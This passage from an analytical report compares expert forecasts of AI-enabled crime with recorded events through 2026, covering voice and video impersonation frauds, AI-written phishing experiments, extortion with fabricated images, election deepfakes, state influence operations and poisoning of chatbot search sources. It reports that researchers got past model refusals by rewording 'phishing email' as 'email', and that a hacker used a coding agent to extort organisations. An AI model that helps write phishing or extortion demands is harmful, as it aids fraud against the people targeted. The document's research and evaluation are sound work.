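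The team then gave a 204-question survey to 22 experts, half from universities and half from industry, which the team defined to include government agencies. Respondents rated each capability from 1 to 7 on four aspects, which the team took from the UCL workshop but defined somewhat differently. Profit (P) is what an attacker gains from using AI instead of other methods. Achievability (A) is how easy it is to use AI for the task, and harm (H) is the resulting damage. A high defeatability (D) score means the attack is easy to stop, the reverse of UCL's scale.

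After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the team calculated a threat score:

T = H × ½(P + A) / D

The average of profit and achievability represents the attacker's motivation. Dividing that average by defeatability gives the risk, and multiplying the risk by harm gives the threat. The formula treats profit as a reason to attack, whereas the UCL formula counted it as part of the impact. The team called a threat significant if its score was above 1.

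Suppose a capability scores 0.8 for harm, 0.7 for profit, 0.7 for achievability and 0.5 for defeatability. Its motivation score is 0.7, its risk is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and its threat score is 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, which is above the threshold of 1 for a significant threat. If five of the 22 respondents had rated it two points easier to stop, the threat score would have fallen below 1. The boundary between significant and insignificant threats is therefore much less certain than the order of the capabilities at the top and bottom of the ranking.

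The number of significant threats is uncertain because the paper's summary gives 24 of 33, while its results section gives 23, or 72%. That percentage fits a total of 32, which is also the number of capabilities on the paper's chart.

Impersonation came first on the chart, followed by tailored phishing, the theft of AI models and biometric spoofing (fooling a fingerprint or face scanner). Respondents thought the top three were easy to carry out, profitable, very harmful and hard to prevent. Ordinary phishing campaigns also ranked high, although respondents thought them relatively easy to stop. The team reasoned that AI would increase both the number and the quality of messages, so some would get through even if 99% failed.

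The order of the seven broader categories was different, because each category's score is the average of its members' scores. Exploit development, which includes finding software flaws and working out how a program functions, came first. Social engineering, the manipulation of people, came second even though it includes impersonation, and information gathering came third.

Academics and industry respondents agreed on those three categories but on little else. Industry respondents ranked reverse engineering first, in which an attacker reconstructs how a product works and may steal a company's secrets. Academics ranked biometric spoofing first, but it did not make industry's top ten. Mirsky and colleagues suggested that academics knew biometric scanners were easy to fool, and that companies knew they rarely relied on such scanners. Both groups ranked impersonation second, and only two other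 capabilities, tailored phishing and model theft, appeared in both top tens.

With eleven people in each group, some of this disagreement could be due to chance. The team calculated a margin of error of about 20%, but that calculation assumes a random sample. The respondents were experts the team could reach, and some worked at the team's own institutions, including Microsoft, Purdue and the University of Cagliari.

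The questionnaire results have no time horizon, but the team added its own expectations for "the next few years". It expected more phishing calls with deepfaked voices, and it expected attackers to hit many organisations at once instead of a few in secret. It expected AI to help mainly at the beginning and end of an attack. In between, an attacker has to find a way through an unfamiliar network, and the team thought software was unlikely to do this by itself soon. This last expectation is useful for a later check because, unlike most statements in this literature, it rules something out.

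The journal version, also titled *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023), draws on 35 respondents, 16 from academia and 19 from industry. It mentions government respondents more prominently than the first version but gives no separate number for them. It lists 32 capabilities and rates 19 as significant. Social engineering is now the top-ranked category, and both groups now rank impersonation first. Their top tens share six capabilities, up from three. The text still lists model theft among the top three threats, but it is eighth in the new chart, so the claim is apparently left over from the first version.

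The second version looks more accurate in hindsight, partly because it was written later. The manuscript, finished in November 2022, ranked impersonation first and explained that ranking by citing recent frauds that had used deepfakes. The 2021 version is therefore the fairer test of what experts could foresee.

### Surveys about managing AI

Two larger surveys covered AI governance, the rules and oversight that governments and companies apply to the technology. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They were not experts, but they had to give more precise answers than most of the experts did. They estimated how likely each challenge was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then around the world. They chose among seven ranges, from less than 5%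 to more than 95%. The researchers converted each range to its midpoint, so "somewhat likely", meaning 60–80%, counted as 70%.

Such answers come close to being dated forecasts, but whether they are judged correct could depend on which record is used, because the phrase "large numbers of people" is vague. The AI-related complaints that the FBI counted for 2025 might not qualify, while the far larger number of victims suggested by Gallup's survey surely would.

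*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a September and October 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage various issues carefully over the next ten years. Each respondent saw five of the 13 issues, chosen at random, so at most about 200 people rated any one issue.

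The five highest-scoring issues were bias in criminal justice, the safety of driverless vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. Most of these concern accidents, unfairness or the routine behaviour of companies. Mass surveillance comes closest to misuse, and governments are the most likely offenders. The American public's top five also included data privacy, surveillance and driverless vehicles.

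The scores are too close together to support a fine ranking. On a scale from 0 to 3, almost every issue averaged about 2.5 among the researchers. The main exception was competition between the United States and China, which averaged 1.77 among researchers and 2.52 among the public. Zhang and colleagues suggested that researchers may have thought this risk was real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. The other scores are ambiguous in the same way, because a respondent could rate a problem as important to manage because it was likely, because it was severe or because management would help. The high score for driverless vehicles is therefore no evidence that researchers expected terrorists to use them.

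### Agreement and closing dates

The table compares the lists and rankings of misuse threat by threat. "Listed" means that a threat appears in a report, whether or not its authors thought the threat likely.

| Threat | UCL ranking | Brundage and colleagues | Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | Mirsky and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation by voice or video | High, 1st | Listed | Listed | 1st |
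| Tailored phishing | High | Listed | Listed | 2nd |
| AI-written or AI-made disinformation | High | Listed | Listed | Outside scope |
| Driverless vehicles in attacks | High | Listed | Listed, mainly as targets | Outside scope |
| Automated hacking | Medium | Listed | Listed | Finding software flaws: 12th |
| Fooling face or fingerprint scanners | Medium (faces only) | In general terms only | Listed | 4th |
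| Attack drones | Medium | Listed | Listed | Outside scope |
| Fake sexual images | No entry | No scenario | Listed | Outside scope |

The agreement on impersonation and phishing is the strongest pattern, but the four opinions were not fully independent. Mirsky's team borrowed the UCL workshop's criteria, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe co-wrote the Oxford report and both governance surveys. Everyone could also read the same news stories and see the same demonstrations.

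Many of the differences come from scope. A survey about threats to organisations has no reason to include propaganda, and a workshop on crime may leave out surveillance that a government has made legal. The disagreement about biometric scanners is more genuine. UCL's delegates expected tricking face recognition to lead mostly to small crimes, whereas Mirsky's academics, who were thinking of organisations that protect their doors and accounts with scanners, considered biometric spoofing the worst threat.

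Apart from some one-year forecasts, only the Oxford report covers a stated period that has now ended. The one-year forecasts include a 2017 poll at the Black Hat security conference and a 2020 survey by the research firm Forrester, cited by Mirsky and colleagues, in which 49% of 102 cybersecurity organisations expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. These forecasts concern whether attackers would use AI at all, so they do not help to compare one threat with another.

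| Exercise | What it produced | Horizon ends | Can it be scored fully in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | 19 scenarios and three general predictions | February 2023 | Yes for the predictions, though their wording is loose; the scenarios only as a list |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Probabilities and importance ratings from the public | 2028 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Importance ratings from researchers | 2029 | No, and importance is not a forecast |
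| UCL workshop | Ranking of 20 crimes | Early 2034 | No, only provisionally |
| King and co-authors | List by type of offence | None given | No, only for coverage |
| Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | List of existing and possible misuse | None given | No, only for coverage |
| Mirsky and colleagues (2021) | Ranking of threats to organisations | None given | No, but its order can be compared with events so far |

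## Impersonation, phishing and extortion

Impersonation and tailored phishing led both expert rankings published in these years, and the UCL delegates put large-scale blackmail just below them. Criminals now use AI for impersonation and phishing much as the delegates described. They also use it for blackmail, but mostly not in the way the delegates imagined. For all three crimes, the evidence that criminals use AI is much better than the evidence of how much they gain from it.

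### Impersonation for fraud

A fraudster needs a victim who can move money and someone to impersonate whom the victim would obey or want to help. The fraudster feeds recordings of that person, perhaps from a conference talk or a social media clip, into software that copies the voice and, for a video call, the face. The fraudster can type lines for the software to speak, play clips prepared in advance, or talk while the software changes their voice. The story has to give the victim a reason to pay quickly and tell nobody, because a bank can often stop a transfer reported within hours.

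The first known case came in March 2019, one month after the UCL workshop. The chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the German parent company. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reports that the caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. According to the security company Sophos, the victim recognised his boss's slight German accent and the "melody" of his voice. The account comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the companies. The AI Incident Database, which relies on a single press report, still describes the use of AI as alleged, and a skilled human mimic could have made the same call.

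A larger fraud followed in January 2020 but became public only in late 2021, through court papers. Investigators from the United Arab Emirates said callers had cloned a company director's voice and persuaded a bank manager to transfer $35 million.

In the best-known case, in January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in London. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public videos and that the fake colleagues hardly interacted with him. If so, the fraud used the kind of scripted fake that already existed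 in 2019.

The UCL organisers expected interactive fakes to come next, and the FBI now describes something similar. Some applicants in online job interviews appear to use cloned or altered voices that do not quite match their lip movements or coughs. The FBI thinks most of them want access to the employer's computer network more than a salary.

The FBI's 2025 figures are the most detailed official count of frauds connected with AI. The table shows the complaints that carry the FBI's AI label, with shares and averages calculated from the published totals. Business email compromise is fraud in which someone poses as a manager or supplier to trick a company into paying.

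| Crime type | Complaints with AI label | Share of all complaints of this type | Losses with AI label | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | $34,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
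| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | $13,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | $27,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | $1,700 |

The FBI counts a victim's whole loss if the victim mentions AI, even if AI supplied only one fake photograph in a deception that lasted months, so these losses were not necessarily caused by AI. Not all the cases involve impersonation, either. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the labelled losses, and it includes both fake celebrity endorsements and chatbots that keep up thousands of conversations with possible victims. The FBI does not say how much was lost to each.

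Victims also find it hard to tell whether they heard a cloned voice. In *AI crime*, an article published by the UN crime research institute UNICRI, Maras notes that many reports of voice cloning rest on victims who say they heard a relative screaming or asking for help. A frightened parent may mistake an actor for their child, and engineers can seldom check afterwards because few people record such calls. Maras writes that nobody really knows how common AI crime is worldwide, because countries define and count it differently.

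The delegates scored impersonation lower on profit than on any other criterion because they expected individuals to be easier targets than institutions. Complaint counts support that expectation. Among FBI complaints labelled as involving AI, investment and romance frauds, which mostly hit individuals, outnumber business email compromise by 37 to 1. The ratio among all FBI complaints is about 4 to 1, so reported AI fraud is concentrated on individuals much more than reported fraud in general. Part of the difference may be due to AI going unnoticed, since an accountant who pays a false invoice has no reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote it. Companies may also prefer to tell their bank or insurer rather than the FBI.

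The inference that easy targets would mean modest profits was weaker. One successful call to a company can bring in as much as hundreds of calls to families. The Arup fraud alone took about five-sixths as much as all the AI-labelled business email compromise that Americans reported in 2025. Victims reported only a little over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, which is close to the delegates' example of a fake child who asks elderly parents for money. Even if all those callers used cloned voices, such scams would account for only about 0.6% of all AI-labelled losses.

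### Tailored phishing

An attacker can now automate every step of tailored phishing. A program searches the web for each email address on a list, and a language model picks out the facts about its owner and writes a short profile. The model then chooses a plausible sender and writes a message with a link. The program records who clicks, and the attacker can use the results to improve the next batch.

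No particular case marks the start of AI-written phishing, because text doesn't reliably show whether an AI wrote it. Experiments can still measure how well such phishing works. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Of those sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person could correct the system's work.

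The equal scores are weaker evidence of the AI system's skill than they seem. Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error for a 54% rate is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The experts also tailored their email only loosely, sending one message about interdisciplinary research jobs to their whole group, while the AI system tailored a separate message to each person.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university. This time a researcher wrote 100 individual messages by hand, with five minutes to read about each recipient and two minutes to write. These messages did more than twice as well as the AI-written ones.

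| Experiment | Generic email | Tailored by people | Tailored by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | 12% | 54% (same email for the whole group) | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people | 4.1% (human-written), 3.7% (AI-written) | 24.2% | 10.0% |

Several differences could explain why the AI system matched people in one experiment and not in the other. Heiding's team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of 2024, and let its software browse for information. Czybik's team used smaller models that an attacker could run in private. The German employees also knew that a phishing exercise was coming and had been told not to click. A much smaller test, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), compared text messages by GPT-4 with messages students wrote under time pressure. Its 25 participants said they would click on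 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students' messages, a difference too small to show which were more effective.

Czybik and colleagues say that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but part of that increase comes from differences between the recipients. The tailored emails could go only to employees with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to employees without any, who clicked less. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have an online presence, and the published click rates for this group average about 6%. Compared with that rate, tailoring somewhat less than doubled clicks.

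More information about the target did not make the emails more effective either. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the tailored emails, compared with more than 12% for everyone else. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the details, and people with a large public presence may also be more wary.

*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the models were simple and the participants had been trained and warned. A warning should lower click rates, but it does so for generic emails too, so the ratio between the two rates need not change. The university, however, let all the messages past its spam filter, which worked in the attackers' favour.

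The delegates' main argument was about cost, and the experiments strongly support it. Emails from Czybik's system cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. The human writer took seven minutes per email, which at an assumed wage of $30 an hour comes to $3.50 per email and about $14 per click. That is nearly fifty times the system's cost per click, even though the human emails were clicked more often. At a wage of $3 an hour, a click would still cost almost five times as much with a human writer.

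Data from real inboxes show that attackers have taken up AI quickly, but more for spam than for targeted fraud. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda ran software that detects AI-written text on malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They set the software's threshold using emails sent before ChatGPT's release, almost none of which a language model could have written. By April 2025, Columbia Engineering reports, AI was writing 51% of the spam and about 14% of business email compromise messages, which usually address a particular employee. The sample excludes emails that got past Barracuda's filters, and these may well be the best written.

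Some of the spam came in many slightly different versions. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), attackers appear to be testing which wording gets past filters and draws the most clicks. The delegates had predicted that attackers would do this.

Phishing closely tailored to an individual still seems to be rare. Czybik and colleagues cite a Barracuda study in which targeted phishing made up only 0.1% of all phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. Brundage and colleagues had said that a rise in the proportion of phishing that is tailored would be a sign that their forecast was coming true. The available data show a rise in AI-written phishing, which is not necessarily tailored.

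The delegates also thought the crime would be hard to stop. AI companies have trouble preventing their models from writing phishing emails, since a good one differs from an honest email only in its purpose. Heiding and colleagues got around most models' refusals by asking for an "email" instead of a "phishing email". Detection looked more promising. When the team asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether emails were suspicious, it caught 97% of 363 phishing messages and raised no false alarms. But the set included only 18 legitimate emails, and a filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in fifty could easily raise no false alarms in a sample that small.

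### Large-scale blackmail

Ordinary blackmail is profitable only if the victim will pay more to protect a secret than the criminal spent finding it. The delegates expected AI to reduce that cost by searching personal data for secrets automatically, but they thought the amount of data needed would make this difficult.

Anthropic reported the closest documented case in August 2025. A hacker had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, work out how much each could pay and write each a tailored demand. This is the predicted method, but used on a small scale and against companies and public bodies. Criminals do not yet seem to search the private data of thousands of ordinary people for secrets.

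In the form of extortion that spread, the extortionist copies an ordinary photograph from social media, uses an app to turn it into a nude or sexual image, and threatens to send it to the victim's family, classmates or employer. The extortionist doesn't need to find a real secret, which was the step the delegates considered hardest. The threat works because the victim can't count on other people to recognize that the image is fake. In November 2024 extortionists sent such images to more than 100 public servants in Singapore, including five ministers, and demanded $50,000 in cryptocurrency.

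The UCL organisers came close to predicting extortion with AI-generated images. They mentioned that AI could fabricate evidence when data about a victim hinted at a secret but contained no proof. They also described a crude scam of the time, in which criminals claimed to have filmed people through their own webcams and hoped that some would panic. The organisers suspected that few people paid. Image generators later let extortionists send a fabricated picture instead of only claiming to have footage.

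Fabricated images still seem to account for a small part of sexual extortion. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. In many of these cases, the criminal posed as a possible partner and obtained real pictures. Only 1,764 extortion complaints of any kind were labeled as involving AI. This count is probably more complete than the one for phishing, since people who never posed for a nude photograph know that it is fake. They may still call it "edited" or "photoshopped" when they complain, and many are too ashamed to complain.

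The AI label also covers other kinds of extortion. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were altering photographs to use as "proof of life" in fake kidnappings. They send the pictures to relatives of the supposed hostage, who is in fact safe and unaware of the scam.

Reports of sexual extortion for money among under-18s in Britain rose between 2024 and 2025, according to *Online Harms* (2026), a threat assessment by the National Crime Agency. The agency thinks awareness campaigns probably contributed by encouraging victims to come forward, and it does not attribute the increase to AI.

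The delegates expected high profits and average harm, but present evidence suggests that the profits are lower and the harm greater than they expected. The average loss in extortion complaints with the AI label was about $1,700, the lowest in the table above. The harm to a victim can go far beyond the financial loss. By early 2023, before fabricated images were common, US investigators had linked the sexual extortion of minors for money to at least 20 suicides.

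### The part that AI played

*AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) gives the fullest account of the police view. Burton's team at Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, concluded that criminals were still at an early stage of using AI, but that growth in its use was accelerating substantially. They saw this growth most clearly in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and sexual images of children.

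Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* explains that the team spent four months interviewing officials, police and companies in Britain and Europe. The finding of acceleration is therefore mainly a judgement by people who see many cases, without a national count to check it against. The team wanted the National Crime Agency to set up an AI crime taskforce that would collect data from all British forces on how criminals use AI. The agency promised to "closely examine" the proposals, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*.

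A year later, the National Crime Agency's assessment was less alarming. It found that criminals used AI to translate, improve their scripts, tailor emails in bulk and forge identity documents, but it saw no evidence that the overall fraud threat changed substantially during 2025. The monthly number of fraud reports peaked in July and October, then fell back to its level at the start of the year.

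The longer record offers some support for the common objection that most of these frauds would have happened without AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. They took another three years to double, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. Phishing complaints fell from about 300,000 in 2023 (a figure from Heiding and colleagues) to 191,561 in 2025. Much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud, the largest category of loss, comes from compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked people to run the scams by hand.

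Researchers who study criminals' use of AI also describe modest changes. The Columbia study's lead author said attackers mainly used AI to remove errors from their emails, not to change their strategy. An analysis of more than 100 million posts on underground forums found that many criminals struggle to use AI well, according to Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools*.

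Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked chatbots for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Their paper, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), describes the current risk from text models as relatively minimal. That result does not extend to cloned voices or fake video. The institute also warns, in *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, that fraudsters hide their methods and that reports often do not specify which models the fraudsters used.

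The objection is strongest for investment fraud and phishing, which people already did without AI and which AI mostly makes cheaper. It applies to some extent to voice cloning, since criminals have long posed as grandchildren in trouble without any software. It is weakest for video calls like the one at Arup, where a suspicious employee paid because he saw faces he knew, and for fabricated nude images, which used to take skill with editing software. Total losses can't show whether the objection is right, because many other factors affect them and nobody knows what they would have been without AI.

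The objection matters less for the accuracy of the ranking than for policy. The delegates predicted that criminals would use AI for these crimes and that the crimes would do serious damage. They did not predict how much of that damage would not have happened without AI. But if AI has mainly replaced human writers and callers, the threat they ranked first has so far added less to crime than its rank suggests.

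### Extent and arrival of the three crimes

Blackmail has two rows because the form that spread differs so much from the one the delegates rated.

| Crime | Extent | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation for fraud | Widespread | Middle (2022 to 2023) |
| Tailored phishing | Widespread | Middle (2022 to 2023) |
| Large-scale blackmail by mining personal data | Isolated | Not yet |
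| Extortion with fabricated intimate images | Repeated | Middle (2022 to 2023) |

Impersonation counts as widespread by both the FBI's figures and Gallup's much higher estimate of AI-assisted scams. Only a handful of cases from before 2022 are public, which is too few to say that it arrived early, although victims and banks may not have disclosed others.

The rating for phishing depends on what counts as tailored. Emails that impersonate an employee's boss or supplier count, and if AI writes about one in seven of those that a large security company catches, the total must be well into the thousands. If tailoring required personal details about the recipient, the extent would be "repeated". The arrival date is based on the Columbia data, in which AI-written attacks begin to increase after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

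The FBI warned about extortion with fabricated sexual images in June 2023, after reports rose from that April, so "middle" is the most likely code for when this crime arrived. But much of the evidence from other countries dates from 2024, so a strict coder could choose "late". The 1,764 extortion complaints with an AI label fall short of the "thousands" needed for "widespread", and not all of them involved sexual images.

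The row for mined personal data is the right comparison for the UCL ranking, because it matches the crime that the delegates scored. Counting the fabricated images instead would make a poor prediction look fairly good, even though the organisers mentioned that possibility only once.

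## Political deepfakes and machine-written propaganda

In June 2018 several researchers bet cocktails on whether a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign before the end of the year. Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that one would. According to Political Wire's *Will deepfakes disrupt the midterm elections* (2018), which quotes Wired, the campaign could be anywhere in the world, but the video had to pass two million views before anyone debunked it. No video met these terms, so Crootof lost. Tim Hwang, who also took part in the bet, later wrote a forecast, *Deepfakes* (2020), for a NATO research centre.

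In April 2018 BuzzFeed published a deepfake of Barack Obama that drew about five million views on Facebook and another five million on YouTube, according to *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020). Its makers wanted to show how easily video could be manipulated, and they revealed the trick. In 2019 someone altered a clip of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to make her speech sound slurred. The clip was meant to mislead and passed three million views, but it needed only simple editing. Valley News reported at the time that AI-made videos had not yet caused a political scandal in the United States.

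The wager combined three questions that have turned out to have different answers: whether people make such material, whether a large audience sees it, and whether it changes opinions or votes. The same questions apply to three of the crimes that the UCL delegates ranked. The delegates put AI-authored fake news and impersonation, which includes impersonation of public figures, in the high tier. They put bias exploitation, which means manipulating the systems that rank and recommend content, in the low tier. For impersonation, the questions apply only to cases involving public figures.

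### Elections from 2020 to 2026

Deepfakes did not influence the 2020 US presidential election, according to *Meme Warfare* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021). Cruder material was more successful, such as a clip whose viewers mistook a crease in Joe Biden's shirt for a hidden wire.

Deceptive fakes of politicians became more common over the next three years. In March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian news site to post a fake video of President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread of a party leader discussing buying votes. Other fakes began as jokes, such as a video of Ron DeSantis quitting the US presidential race, which PolitiFact traced to meme accounts that had posted it with the hashtag #deepfake.

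By 2024 almost anyone could make political deepfakes and machine-written propaganda. In January, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice, and within weeks the US communications regulator banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections. Yet Tuquero concluded in *'Not the AI election'* (2024) that AI had not defined the campaign. People who wanted to mislead voters still mostly used staged scenes and old pictures with false captions. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's elections in Europe, according to Vice's *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election* (2024).

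Some of the most visible political uses of AI that year are hard to call misuse. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party published an AI-generated video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Presumably few viewers thought he was alive. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency, but that does not show that the video helped him.

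The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published running totals, the first in May and the second in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The third was $137 million, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) in Fortune. The last figure was $187 million, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), a short Nieman Lab item that credits the journalism institute Poynter.

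| Date of count | AI-made ads found | Spending to promote them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million |
| Published 12 November 2026 | Not given | $187 million |

For the whole 2024 campaign, the project had found less than $50,000. Closer searching may explain part of the increase, but campaigns also changed their minds. PolitiFact cites a 2025 study in which campaigns said they had avoided generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. By 2026 Republicans in particular were less worried, and they told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026) that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads in the October count and 88% of the spending.

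These totals undercount AI use in advertising because the project finds ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own coders, and so misses subtle uses. They also overstate misuse, since they include the full cost of an ad even if AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake. More than 70% of the October ads carried no disclosure, though many places do not require one.

The campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, used a deceptive deepfake that showed his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue he never gave. PolitiFact found a borderline case in the same race, an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico read aloud posts that the real Talarico had written.

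The spending is better evidence about the audience than about production, because almost all of it pays for airtime and placement. At an assumed price of $50 per thousand showings, $187 million buys more than 3.7 billion showings. So by 2026 large audiences were certainly seeing AI-made political material, and some of it was fabricated. It is less clear whether any single deepfake would have won Crootof her bet, since opponents and reporters usually expose an attack ad within hours.

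Talarico won the Texas race, although Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republicans lost up and down the ballot. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) points to growing evidence that such ads can backfire. The election results are weak evidence either way, because a party that loses in a bad year might have lost by more without its ads, and nobody can know how the Texas race would have gone without them.

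### Covert operations by states

Unlike domestic campaigns, which put their names on their ads, foreign governments usually hide behind invented people and organisations. Most of what the public knows about these governments' use of AI comes from the companies whose tools they use.

OpenAI's first report on the subject, in May 2024, found operations that mixed machine-written and human-written material. AI helped them write more and translate better, but Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, told Michigan Public (2024) that it did not solve their main problem, distribution. An article that nobody credible passes on reaches few people, however fluent it is. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes an example from later that year, an Iranian operation that generated articles about US and British politics for five websites of its own and comments for more than a dozen fake personas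 on X.

Two years later, Iranian operatives had found a way to reach readers without building their own audience. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that they used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets, whose editors did not check who their freelancers were, published them.

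Other operations use AI more for office work than for writing propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI checked 36 articles published under the experts' names and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. ChatGPT had not written the website. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation, whose operators posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help polishing reports on their own work.

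Bans do not end propaganda operations. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier and that had since begun making videos with other companies' tools. When operations switch tools, the record becomes less complete, because each company can see only the activity on its own services. The operations that investigators catch may also be the careless ones.

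### Rankings and the sources of chatbots

The UCL organisers described bias exploitation as already widespread in search results and video recommendations. Chatbots have since become another system worth manipulating. Many of them search the web before answering, so anyone who can influence which pages they find and use can influence the answer without altering the software.

Campaigns now pay for advice on influencing chatbots' answers. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a left-wing group that tracks how language models describe candidates and suggests ways to change it, and a right-wing centre that studies which sources the models cite. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation, only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source on the election, but about two in five had received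 election information from an AI search summary. Publishing pages that a chatbot is likely to use is misuse if the pages are false or conceal who is behind them, and is otherwise ordinary publicity.

The best-known state effort is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages and have few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, academics questioned four chatbots and found false claims in only about 5% of the answers, mostly on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. NewsGuard's figure was probably higher partly because some of its prompts tried to elicit the false claims. Influencing chatbots this way seems to work best on subjects with little other coverage, so it is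 more useful for spreading false claims about local politicians than about presidential candidates.

People with access to the chatbot itself have a more direct way to spread propaganda. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once. A chatbot that mentioned its owner's preferred view only when it fit the conversation would be much harder to spot, and researchers have now tested how well this works.

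### Open and covert persuasion

Experiments can measure effects on opinions better than election results can, because researchers randomly assign what each person hears. Two experiments from 2026 seem at first to contradict each other.

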